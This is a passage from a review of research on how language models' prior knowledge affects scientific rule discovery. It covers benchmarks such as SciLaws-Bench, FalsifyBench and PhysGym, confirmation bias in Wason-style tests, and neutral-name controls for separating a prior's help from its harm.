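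### Laws published after training

The 24 recent laws are a useful check because the models can't have memorised them. When given no observations, none of the nine models wrote any of these laws exactly. If the gap existed only because models recall the original formula, it should disappear on these laws.

With four fixed observations, the gap between original and altered laws shrank but didn't disappear. Under the strict standard, GPT-6 Astra found the law in 15 of 72 runs (20.8%) for the recent originals and 7 of 72 (9.7%) for the altered versions. The other models also did better on the originals, though some by only a few percentage points. Something besides recalled formulas must have made the altered laws harder.

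Added complexity is a likely reason. One recent law concerns davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth that changes its crystal structure at a certain temperature. In the original law, this temperature rises linearly with pressure. In the altered version, it follows a curve that meets the line at both ends of the pressure range. Determining the curve takes at least three observations, one more than the line needs, and a model that measures only at the two ends would get the same results under either law.

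More observations helped with the altered recent laws. Astra's weak success rose from 41.7% with four fixed observations to 65.3% with eight, and reached 98.6% when Astra could choose its own experiments with no fixed limit. In that last setting, the gap in strict success fell to less than three percentage points (14 runs against 12), which could easily be chance with so few runs. Successful searches for altered laws usually took between 9 and 64 experiments, far more than the four in the main comparison.

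Prior knowledge still helps somewhat with the recent laws. Without any observations, Astra made accurate predictions for 23.6% of the original laws, probably by working from the task description and related physics, but for none of the altered ones. The gap on recent laws may therefore reflect both added complexity and general expectations about physics, and SciGame has no version of the tasks that separates the two.

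With its own experiments, Astra found 16.7% of the altered recent laws exactly but only 1.7% of the altered historical ones. This difference could come entirely from the number of changes made to each law, so it doesn't show that a famous formula is harder to replace than an obscure one. Zhao and colleagues list three changes for each historical law they altered, while many of the altered recent laws have just one input replaced by a curved version of itself.

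### Adding a new term to a published law

In SciLaws-Bench, from September 2026, Huang and colleagues measured how well models already knew each law and then looked at whether this affected the search for a new one. The benchmark has 118 problems from six scientific disciplines, based on 381 papers.

In the part called SciLaws-Parallel, several AI agents proposed new variants of a published formula, and a judge chose one that was simple and physically plausible. For example, a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for energy that the rock absorbs along the way. Huang and colleagues then built a simulator from the new formula, with noise based on the real data. A model starts with no observations, chooses what to measure and submits a formula after at most 30 turns. A judge model scores the submission 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form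 with most of the added terms and 1 for the complete new law. This judge's scores agreed well with those of human experts (weighted kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the judge that rated relationships in HypoBench).

To test what the models had memorised, Huang and colleagues gave each of 14 models only the names and descriptions of a problem's variables and asked five times for the published formula. They counted a formula as memorised if at least three of the model's answers matched it. Eleven formulas were memorised by all 14 models, 61 by only some of them, and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised the most, but still only 44.1% of the formulas.

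| Familiarity of the published formula | Problems | Recovered at least the published form | Recovered the full new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models knew it | 11 | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model knew it | 46 | 61% | 12–13% |

Familiarity helped models find the part they already knew, but it made no visible difference to how often they found the whole new law. That rate was also 12% to 13% for the 61 problems in between.

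The Beer–Lambert task shows this clearly. The Beer–Lambert law describes how much light passes through a solution:

$$I = I_0\,e^{-\alpha c \ell}.$$

$I_0$ is the incoming light, $c$ is the concentration, $\ell$ is the length of the light's path and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the substance absorbs light. All 14 models recovered this published form, but none recovered the full hidden law. A model could earn half marks on this problem by recalling a formula from a chemistry textbook. Such partial credit also inflates average scores. GPT-4o-mini averaged 33.5% over all the problems without recovering any complete law.

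If a strong prior stopped models from finding new laws, they should recover the full law least often on the most familiar problems. The recovery rate is instead flat across familiarity, though this might hide two effects that cancel out. Models have to find the published form before they can find the complete law. Among runs that found the published form, about 14% on the familiar problems went on to the full law, compared with about 20% on the unfamiliar ones. Knowing a formula could therefore make a model more likely to stop once it has found that formula.

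That difference is weak evidence, since the familiar group has only 11 problems. Selection could also explain the difference. If a model finds an unfamiliar published form from data alone, the problem is probably fairly easy or the model fairly strong, and either would make the full law easier to find.

Results on real data also suggest that models submit what they remember. In the other part of the benchmark, SciLaws-Real, models tried to find formulas that fit existing measurements better than the published ones. On average, they beat the best published formula on 12% of the familiar problems and 36% of the unfamiliar ones, and roughly tied with it on 49% and 16%, respectively. In one familiar problem about gravity, GPT-5.5 recalled the published formula and matched its score. In an unfamiliar one about the efficiency of cooling machines, it fitted a new formula that did much better. But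 well-known formulas may be well known partly because they fit the data closely, which would leave less to improve.

GPT-6, the strongest model, did far better than the average, recovering the full new law in 42% of all the problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model knew. This makes it hard to argue that strong models can't produce unfamiliar laws. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.7% on altered historical laws in SciGame, but the tests differ in several ways. SciLaws-Bench compares the structure of a formula, while SciGame requires an exact match. Huang and colleagues also chose plausible new terms, so a model's knowledge of science could help it guess them, but that knowledge wouldn't help it guess an arbitrary change to the pendulum law.

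Results from SciLaws-Bench also suggest that models, particularly weaker ones, sometimes fail because they submit a worse hypothesis than the best one they tried. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that models tried during their searches on some of the real-data problems. Several models' best formulas were about equally good, but their final answers were very different. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored an average of 0.14 higher than its submission on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among the results of five separate searches, 60% of its choices were worse than another candidate on fit or scientific validity and no better on the other measure.

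## How models test a hypothesis they already favour

In most of the tests so far, the experimenters chose the data. A model that chooses its own data can also go wrong by testing only cases where its favourite hypothesis is bound to predict correctly. GPT-6 Astra did well with self-chosen experiments in SciGame, but a wrong formula is easier to expose than many wrong rules because its predictions usually fail wherever one measures.

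### Wason's number task

The standard experiment on this comes from a psychology paper, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, wrote down why they chose each set, and learned whether it fitted. When they felt highly confident, they announced what they thought the rule was. The most common first answer was that the numbers increase by two. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12, which would fit. But the rule was only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 50 would have fitted too.

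Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, and 22 got it wrong (one never announced a rule). The six had tried 8 triples on average, and the 22 had tried fewer than 4. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with their own reasons. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples averaged 1.79 among the successful students and 0.24 among the others. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the next triples still fitted it.

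Wason described this as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that was too harsh. They distinguished *positive tests*, cases that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is right, from *negative tests*, cases that shouldn't. If the hypothesis is "increasing by two", 8, 10, 12 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one. People mostly use positive tests, and Klayman and Ha argued that this is often a good strategy. It failed in Wason's task because he had deliberately picked a rule much broader than the one people would guess.

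### When asking about A students is enough

The same reasoning applies to college admission. Suppose a model's hypothesis is that the college admits students with an A in maths and rejects everyone else. It can get correct answers to questions about any applicant. The table shows which questions could disprove the hypothesis.

| What the college really does | Questions about A students | Questions about other students |
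|---|---|---|
| Admits only students with an F | Any of them refutes the A rule | An F student refutes it |
| Admits everyone with a C or better | None refutes it | A B or C student refutes it |
| Admits A students who have a publication | One without a publication refutes it | None refutes it |
| Admits anyone with a publication | One without a publication refutes it | One with a publication refutes it |

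A model that tests only cases it expects to confirm its hypothesis will still discover its error immediately if the college admits only failing students, because the first A student it tests will be rejected. But if the college admits everyone with a C or better, the model can test a hundred A students and get the expected result each time. By Bayes' rule, those results don't change the odds between the rule the model favours and the true one.

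Seeking confirmation therefore does more harm when the true rule overlaps with the expected one than when the two are opposites, and the most harm when the true rule includes the expected one. A partial overlap can also go unnoticed. If the college admits anyone with a publication, a model that tests only typical strong applicants, who have both top grades and publications, will never see the A rule fail.

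An inverted rule is a good test of whether a model relies on its prior but a poor test of how well the model investigates. A model that refutes the A rule still has to find the F rule. If only the maths grade matters, it can find it by asking five questions, one for each grade. With more features, there are too many combinations to try, so the model has to think of a new hypothesis worth testing.

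### Hidden categories

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's 2, 4, 6 task for language models. It uses words instead of numbers because models have probably read about the original. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the model starts with three examples from a narrower category inside it, such as vertebrates or owls. On each turn, the model states its hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the same model says whether they fit the rule. A game lasts up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess doesn't end it.

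A narrow first guess is reasonable here, because three owls would be a suspicious coincidence if someone had picked animals at random, as in the number game that Padmanabhan and colleagues used. But a model that then tests only other owls will get no evidence that a shark also fits.

Twelve models played 100 games each. Two reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, found the rule in 75% and 68% of their games. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. The smallest models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), also used extended reasoning but found the rule less often than any model without it.

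Models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Across all 12 models, those with more positive tests won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). In Bertolazzi and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of winning with only positive tests were about one sixtieth of the odds with only negative tests. They also checked whether wrong answers from the second copy explained the failures, and found almost no effect.

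The paper calls negative testing the primary driver of success, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The game's design rewards negative testing, because almost every model's hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and a positive test can't refute such a hypothesis. More capable models might also choose better tests and think of better hypotheses, without one causing the other. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own hypothesis with 59% of its tests and GPT-5.2-Chat with only 50%, yet GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate.

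The lost games also suggest that testing was only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2-Chat had moved away from its first idea but not towards the right one. The share of its turns spent on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the true category was 27 percentage points higher in games it lost than in games it won. In 92% of its lost games, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, for example that all the items start with the letter "a".

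### Telling models to test differently

Changing how a model chooses its tests is a better way to find out whether that choice matters. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with number games closer to Wason's. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 are all odd, the middle one is the largest, their signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of 3. Any of these could be the hidden rule. The model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, 45 times each, and succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

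To measure confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model turn each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the triple that the model tested next. The triple is compatible if it fits the guess and incompatible if it doesn't. Let $C_e$ and $I_e$ be the numbers of compatible and incompatible tests in game $e$, up to the first correct guess. The measure is

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}.$$

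A lower ratio means more confirmation bias. At 0.25, one test in five goes against the model's guess. Games the model never solves count the most, because each contributes all 45 tests.

They then tried two instructions that had helped people with Wason's task. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the new triple also fits, the feature probably doesn't matter. *Dual-Goal* calls the triples that fit "DAX" and the rest "MED", and asks for a rule for each. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier study in which people given the DAX and MED version used fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because a positive test of the MED rule covers the cases they would otherwise have neglected.

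The table gives the success rate of the six models that reasoned before answering, with the I:C ratio in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
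| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

With ordinary instructions, every model mostly tested triples that agreed with its guess. The Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal instructions raised the average success rate of six models from 42% to 56%. For the other five entries in the experiment, which were models answering without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success by an average of 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.

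This is good evidence that the instructions help models that reason, but it is less clear that they do so by reducing confirmation bias. QwQ-32B gained 9 points from Think-in-Opposites although its ratio hardly changed. The instruction also explains how to interpret a result, which may help on its own. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so reasoning made the model better at the task but also more likely to seek confirmation. In FalsifyBench, by contrast, the stronger reasoning models used far fewer positive tests.

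Jhaveri and colleagues also worried that a model might succeed only because the hidden rules matched its prior. To check, they gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that all 12 were equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses, Qwen3-8B found the rule in 69% of games, compared with 21% in the main experiment. The comparison is rough, since five different guesses from a list of 12 would include the right rule 42% of the time by luck. But it fits the earlier evidence that models often fail because they never think of the right rule. Better testing mattered less when models had the list. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

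### Transfer to the Blicket task

Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket task to check whether a model that learns to test its guesses better in number games also does so elsewhere. Psychologists designed the task to study how children learn about causes. Some objects are "blickets", which can turn on a machine when placed on it. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one, or exactly one. There were four or eight objects, including two or three blickets.

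Suppose the model's hypothesis is that the machine needs both object 0 and object 2 to turn on. Placing both on the machine is a positive test. The machine will turn on even if object 0 is enough by itself, so the model also has to try leaving one out.

Among models that reasoned, a version of Think-in-Opposites written for this task raised success rates by 9 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 86%. Models that answered without reasoning didn't improve on average.

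Jhaveri and colleagues then collected the tests that Qwen3-32B chose in number games under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, and trained the same model to choose such tests without the instruction. Its success rate rose from 41% to 64% in new number games, and from 57% to 77% in the Blicket task, which wasn't part of the training. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, went from 32% to 34% in the Blicket task, which could easily be chance. But it did get better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. Given up to five retries, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, compared with 33% before the training. The training can therefore improve performance on other tasks, but it is hard to predict from these results which ones.

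### When a teacher gives the wrong rule

In the number and category games, the models gave up hypotheses they had only just invented. They might hold on longer to a rule that seemed well established. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* describes a puzzle with five coloured boxes and 13 keys. It starts with a misleading lesson, in which a teacher explains that each box opens with the key of the same colour. That is true only of the red box. The actual rule is that the number on the key must match the number of shapes on the box. In some versions, the right key sometimes fails.

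The language models always started with the colour rule, whereas 21 of 100 children aged 7 to 10 began with a key of another colour. But GPT-5.2 usually dropped the colour rule quickly. In one run, its first colour-matched key failed, so it tried matching shapes. When that failed too, it counted the shapes on four boxes, tried colour once more, and then proposed the number rule. The next key was the right one but failed because of a simulated fault. GPT-5.2 kept the number rule anyway and went on to open all the boxes.

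The misleading rule didn't always disappear completely. One of GPT-5.2's final programs matched keys by number if they had one, and by colour if they didn't. It would wrongly predict that a blue key with a star opens the blue box. This hypothesis is too broad, so only a positive test (trying such a key) could expose the mistake. A model has no reason to try one when the numbered keys already open every box. DeepSeek V3.2 opened the boxes without finding the true rule. Some of its final programs accepted a match in either shape or number.

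Most of the children did worse at learning the rule. When they later chose keys for new boxes, 15 consistently used the number rule and 30 still matched by colour. But the researchers warn against treating the models as a theory of how children think. The comparison also favours the models, because two of the three versions of the prompt listed the number of shapes on every box, while the children had to pick up the boxes and count.

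In those two versions, the request for a new hypothesis also stated that the old one "performs poorly on existing evidence", so GPT-5.2 didn't have to work out for itself that the colour rule had failed. A teacher's claim in a prompt also differs from a prior learned in training, although matching keys to boxes by colour would probably seem natural even without the lesson.

### When nobody mentions a rule

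Scientists often have no such warning that their beliefs are wrong. The October 2026 study *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* prompted 12 models to explore a simulated room freely and report what they learned, without giving them a warning or a research question. They had up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold coloured balls and build their own measuring devices. In 14 of the 15 scenes, the researchers had altered one physical law. For example, heavier objects fell more slowly, or balls swapped colours when they touched.

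A run counted as a discovery only if the report completely identified the altered law, including when it applies, and the model's recorded experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none.

Those zeros don't mean that the models noticed nothing. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. By contrast, the evidence supported 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports, but only 19.0% gave the complete law. The researchers scored only the final reports, so they did not count how often a model saw something odd and ignored it.

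In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was about to test a collision when the red ball started moving by itself. It postponed the collision, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset it, which led it to the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. It used only 11 turns per run on average, which left few turns to follow up anything unexpected.

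GPT-6 Astra also stopped early, after about 40 turns, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. Telling it that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue about the scene, raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6%. Each condition appears to have had 42 runs, so discoveries rose from 7 to 12, and some of that increase could be chance. Even with this help, it missed the full law more than two thirds of the time, so failing to notice the alteration can't be the whole explanation.

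Some of the incomplete reports resemble the narrow guesses in Wason's task. In one scene, all free red balls attract each other with a force that depends on distance. GPT-6 Astra established that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not that other red balls do, or how the force varies with distance. More trials with the same two balls at the same distance would only have confirmed that those two attract.

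In another scene, GPT-6 Astra chose the right test. A red and a blue ball had changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was switching between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. More collisions between a red and a blue ball could not have settled the question, because both hypotheses predict the same result. The model instead made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if they were swapping and turn both blue if they were switching. Both stayed red, as the swapping hypothesis predicted.

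The scene with ordinary physics shows the opposite risk. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it because the models claimed that a law had changed or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, pushed a ball equally hard on and off a purely decorative grey tile, saw it travel further on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball had already been moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

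## Separating the help from the harm with neutral names

The inversion gap adds together two effects of a prior. A prior raises the score on a matched rule, where it points to the right answer, and lowers the score on an inverted rule, where it points to the wrong one. To separate these effects, experimenters need a third condition, a *neutral version* of the task whose names give no guidance. Write $M$, $N$ and $I$ for the matched, neutral and inverted scores. Then

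$$M - I = (M - N) + (N - I).$$

The first term on the right is the help from the prior, and the second is the harm. The table gives invented scores for two models.

| | Matched | Neutral | Inverted | Help | Harm | Inversion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Model Q | 80 | 25 | 20 | 55 | 5 | 60 |

Both models have an inversion gap of 60 points, but for different reasons. Model P often finds the rule with neutral names, but misleading names prevent it from doing so. Model Q rarely finds a rule without its prior, so misleading names can't lower its score much further. Teaching a model to give its prior less weight would help P but do almost nothing for Q.

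This calculation assumes that the matched and inverted rules are equally hard for someone with no expectations. Many of SciGame's altered laws were more complicated than the originals, so they would need a separate neutral version. Write $N_M$ for the score on the original law with neutral names and $N_I$ for the score on the altered law with neutral names:

$$M - I = (M - N_M) + (N_M - N_I) + (N_I - I).$$

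The middle term is the difference in difficulty between the two laws. Suppose a model finds the original law in 65% of runs, the same law with neutral names in 30%, the altered law with neutral names in 5%, and the altered law with its usual names in none. Of the 65-point gap, 35 points are help from the prior, 25 are added difficulty, and only 5 are harm from the prior. So real results could show a gap this large even if the prior hardly ever misled the model.

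### Ways to make names neutral

Experimenters can hide the names in several ways, and each can leave something that influences the model.

| Method | In the admission test | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the names | Columns of unlabelled values | A preference for simple or increasing relations |
| Use aliases | "Subject 1" instead of maths | Clues in the descriptions and values |
| Borrow words from another subject | "Birch" and "oak" instead of A and F | Expectations about trees |
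| Invent words | "Blen" and "torv" instead of A and F | Extra difficulty, and clues in the structure of the task |

Invented words can make a task much harder. *DecompSR* (2025) tested models on spatial puzzles in English and in nonsense words, after showing them examples in both. On one-step puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37% in nonsense words, and o4-mini's fell from 99% to 51%. The drop would probably be smaller in the admission test, where a model can find the rule without knowing what the words mean, but any drop would distort the comparison. If invented words lowered model P's neutral score from 55 to 40, its prior would appear to help by 40 points and hurt by 20, instead of 25 and 35.

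The choice of replacement names also affects accuracy. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) renamed the actions in BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. The accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the new names. It did worst when the names suggested a different coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case. When the names were random strings, the model recognised BlocksWorld from its structure and translated the strings back. A neutral score should therefore come from several sets of replacement names.

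Experimenters could avoid familiar structures by inventing a world's objects, properties and operations and choosing the operations' effects at random. A model would have to discover, for example, that "tarving" a "mip" doubles its "sollance". But nothing in such a world would match or contradict common expectations, so there would be no matched or inverted version to compare it with.

Models may also expect some shapes of relation more than others. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) found that the linear relations in tasks written by language models usually sloped upwards. But that preference may depend on meaningful names. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, GPT-4o predicted a correlation of exactly zero for all 50 pairs of variables named with random strings. In an admission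 test, labelling the grades "level 1" to "level 5" could still suggest that higher is better, so unordered symbols would be safer.

### Taking the context away in PhysGym

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into simulations in which a model can run up to 100 experiments and has to find the equation for one quantity. Information is removed in stages. At level 1, the model reads the full problem. Level 2 removes the description of the situation, level 3 removes the meaning of each variable, and level 4 replaces familiar symbols such as $m$ and $v$ with "var_1" and "var_2". The equation is the same at every level.

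| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: full problem | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Level 2: variables with descriptions | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Level 3: familiar symbols only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Level 4: numbered variables | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

Success fell by about half from level 1 to level 4, but this drop overstates how much priors help. At level 1, a model could in principle derive the equation from the description without experiments, so some of the drop comes from losing information about the problem. Replacing only the symbols is closer to a test of names alone. With the symbols replaced, o4-mini solved four fewer of the 97 problems, Gemini five fewer and Claude nine fewer.

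The two reasoning models, Gemini and o4-mini, partly made up for missing context by running more experiments. On the problems it solved, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments at level 1 and 20 at level 4. But on the hardest problems, those with ten or more variables, both models succeeded only at level 1.

Models also failed some problems with more context but solved them with less. A misleading prior could explain this, but so could chance, since Chen and colleagues appear to have run each problem only once per level. PhysGym has no inverted equations, so it can't measure the harm from priors. Even at level 4, a model can expect the answer to look like an equation from physics.

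### When names and examples disagree

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full three-way comparison, although its models predicted numbers instead of writing hypotheses. The researchers first tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets with and without variable names. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

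The names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. With names but no examples, the median $R^2$ was −0.335, worse than always giving the average. A name can suggest which way two quantities are related, but it rarely supplies the exact numbers.

When Ma and colleagues attached names to the wrong columns, the gain from naming them with five examples shrank to 0.046, about what the models gained from the target's name alone. Names from an unrelated field lowered $R^2$ by 0.063 compared with no names, so such names may not be quite neutral.

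Ma and colleagues then built 25 tasks on textbook formulas in which two inputs have different effects. How far a beam bends, for instance, depends much more on its depth than on its width. In every example the depth and width were equal, so the models couldn't tell from the data which input was which. They then had to predict the bending of beams whose depth and width differed. A score of +1 means that the predictions followed the textbook formula, −1 that they followed the formula with the inputs exchanged, and 0 that they favoured neither.

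The median score was 0 with neutral descriptions, between 0.61 and 0.98 with the correct names, depending on the type of formula, and negative when the names were exchanged. The prior was clearly useful here because it supplied something that no number of such examples could.

To measure harm, Ma and colleagues kept the correct names in the prompt but took the examples from the exchanged formula, for which the correct score was −1. After five examples, the models scored −0.86 with neutral descriptions but only −0.24 with names, so the names left them much further from the correct score. After 20 contradicting examples, the names had almost no influence.

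The names' influence ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0 means the names have no effect and 1 means the examples have no effect. For a formula about soil strength, the models kept following what the names suggested even when all five examples contradicted it.

Ma and colleagues found that four of the five models shifted towards the examples roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. This is good evidence that they updated sensibly, but a model can follow Bayes' rule and still start with too strong a prior. The examples contained no random error, so a reasoner who trusted them could have abandoned the textbook formula much sooner.

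### Planning experiments with and without chemical names

In research, a model often has relevant knowledge but few measurements. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 in this situation. Its seven datasets covered proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, metal catalysts and molecules for solar cells. In each of ten rounds, the model chose three to ten combinations to test, then received the results.

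The *default* prompt gave the real names and properties of the chemicals. The *alias* prompt kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The *blind* prompt didn't mention chemistry, and its options had names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

Compared with the blind prompt, prior knowledge was worth about one round of experiments on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 rounds, so the average benefit could be zero. On some datasets the models did worse with the chemical information than without it. No prompt made them reliably better than the average of several standard statistical methods.

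The default and alias prompts often gave similar results, which Akke and colleagues take as a sign that the models reasoned from chemical properties instead of recalling facts about particular names. But the alias prompt kept the real names of amino acids, which were involved in three of the seven datasets, because models could easily identify them from their properties. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence for this interpretation than it seems.

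Aliases did expose memorisation in an eighth dataset, on materials called perovskites. With real names, every model consistently included one of the three best of the 192 candidates in its first round, before seeing any results. The models stopped doing this when given aliases. Akke and colleagues removed the dataset from their main results.

In one reaction, the prior did obvious harm. The best ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst, was the obscure CgMe-PPh. A much more famous ligand, X-Phos, appears 435 times in two large collections of training text that don't mention CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh 5.6% of the time with real names, 22.3% with aliases and 48.5% with the blind prompt. Hiding the names recovered about 17 of the 43 percentage points lost, and also removing the chemical properties recovered the rest. Qwen3.5 showed a similar pattern, but the other three models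 didn't clearly avoid the best ligand.

With all three prompts, the models tended to start with mixtures of only two metals in the catalyst dataset. These mixtures made up roughly a fifth of their choices, compared with 6% for random selection, although most of the best mixtures contained four metals. A model can still prefer simple combinations when a blind prompt hides what the options are.

### Clinging to a prior or overreacting to data

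GPT-5.4's choice of ligands looks like a model clinging to its prior. Yet Akke and colleagues conclude that all five models overreacted to new data. They used a method from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, which relates the change in a belief, $\Delta b$, to the belief before the change, $b$:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it expected to become more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. Its slope $\beta_1$ is therefore zero. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope indicates overreaction.

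He and colleagues found widespread entrenchment when models reasoned about future events, moral and political questions, and reviews of academic papers. Akke and colleagues found overreaction with all three prompts, and the models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. They suggest that models entrench when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive data. In BayesBench's coin experiments, larger models also often moved their beliefs too far.

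Measurement error doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups used a language model to estimate beliefs from written reasoning, and random errors in those estimates push the slope below zero even for a perfect reasoner. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction, while He and colleagues found positive slopes without the correction, so they may have underestimated entrenchment.

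A model can overreact to data and still be misled by its prior, because the prior influences which experiments it runs, and it can't learn from those it doesn't run. GPT-5.4 mentioned X-Phos in 96.7% of rounds but CgMe-PPh in only 22.7%, and in a fifth of its campaigns it never mentioned CgMe-PPh.

### How much models know before they see data

Priors matter partly because they are often right. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (NeurIPS 2025), GPT-4o predicted the signs of real correlations with 78.8% accuracy from descriptions of the variables alone. The researchers had chosen nearly equal numbers of positive and negative correlations, so always guessing "positive" would have been right about half the time. GPT-4o was almost perfect on the strongest correlations and did worst on weak negative ones.

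GPT-4o could also revise its predictions when the description changed. The researchers took 84 pairs whose sign it had predicted correctly and added a fictional context that would plausibly reverse the relation. GPT-4o predicted the reversed sign in 95.2% of cases. This is much easier than an inverted test, because the description contains clues to the change.

A good prior can also help people find surprising results. Experts had marked 15 correlations in data about Chicago as worth investigating, and the researchers mixed these with 100 others. When they ranked all 115 from least to most likely under GPT-4o's prior, eight of the top ten came from the experts' 15.

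Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested priors on full hypotheses about neural-network design. They preregistered their main tests. Models proposed claims, for example that one change to a network helps more when a certain connection is missing. Two public benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, contain measured results for every design they cover, so Yang and Shi could check each claim exactly. The models wrote ten claims either from prior knowledge alone or after choosing about 100 small experiments and reading the results. The table gives the share of claims that were true.

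| Model | NAS-Bench-201, prior only | NAS-Bench-201, with measurements | HPOBench, prior only | HPOBench, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 50% | 89% | 94% |

Random claims would be true 11% of the time on NAS-Bench-201 and 14% on HPOBench, so the priors were very informative. Since both benchmarks are public, the models may have learned some of the results in training.

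Reading measurements made the claims less accurate on NAS-Bench-201. Each experiment changed one part of one network, and that network could be unusual, but Sonnet often followed these results against its prior. When its experiments contradicted the direction it had favoured beforehand, 24% of its claims were true, compared with 56% when the experiments agreed with that direction. Telling Sonnet to propose only claims that its own knowledge also supported raised accuracy from 44% to 60%. Sonnet would have done better to trust its prior more, which fits the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found.

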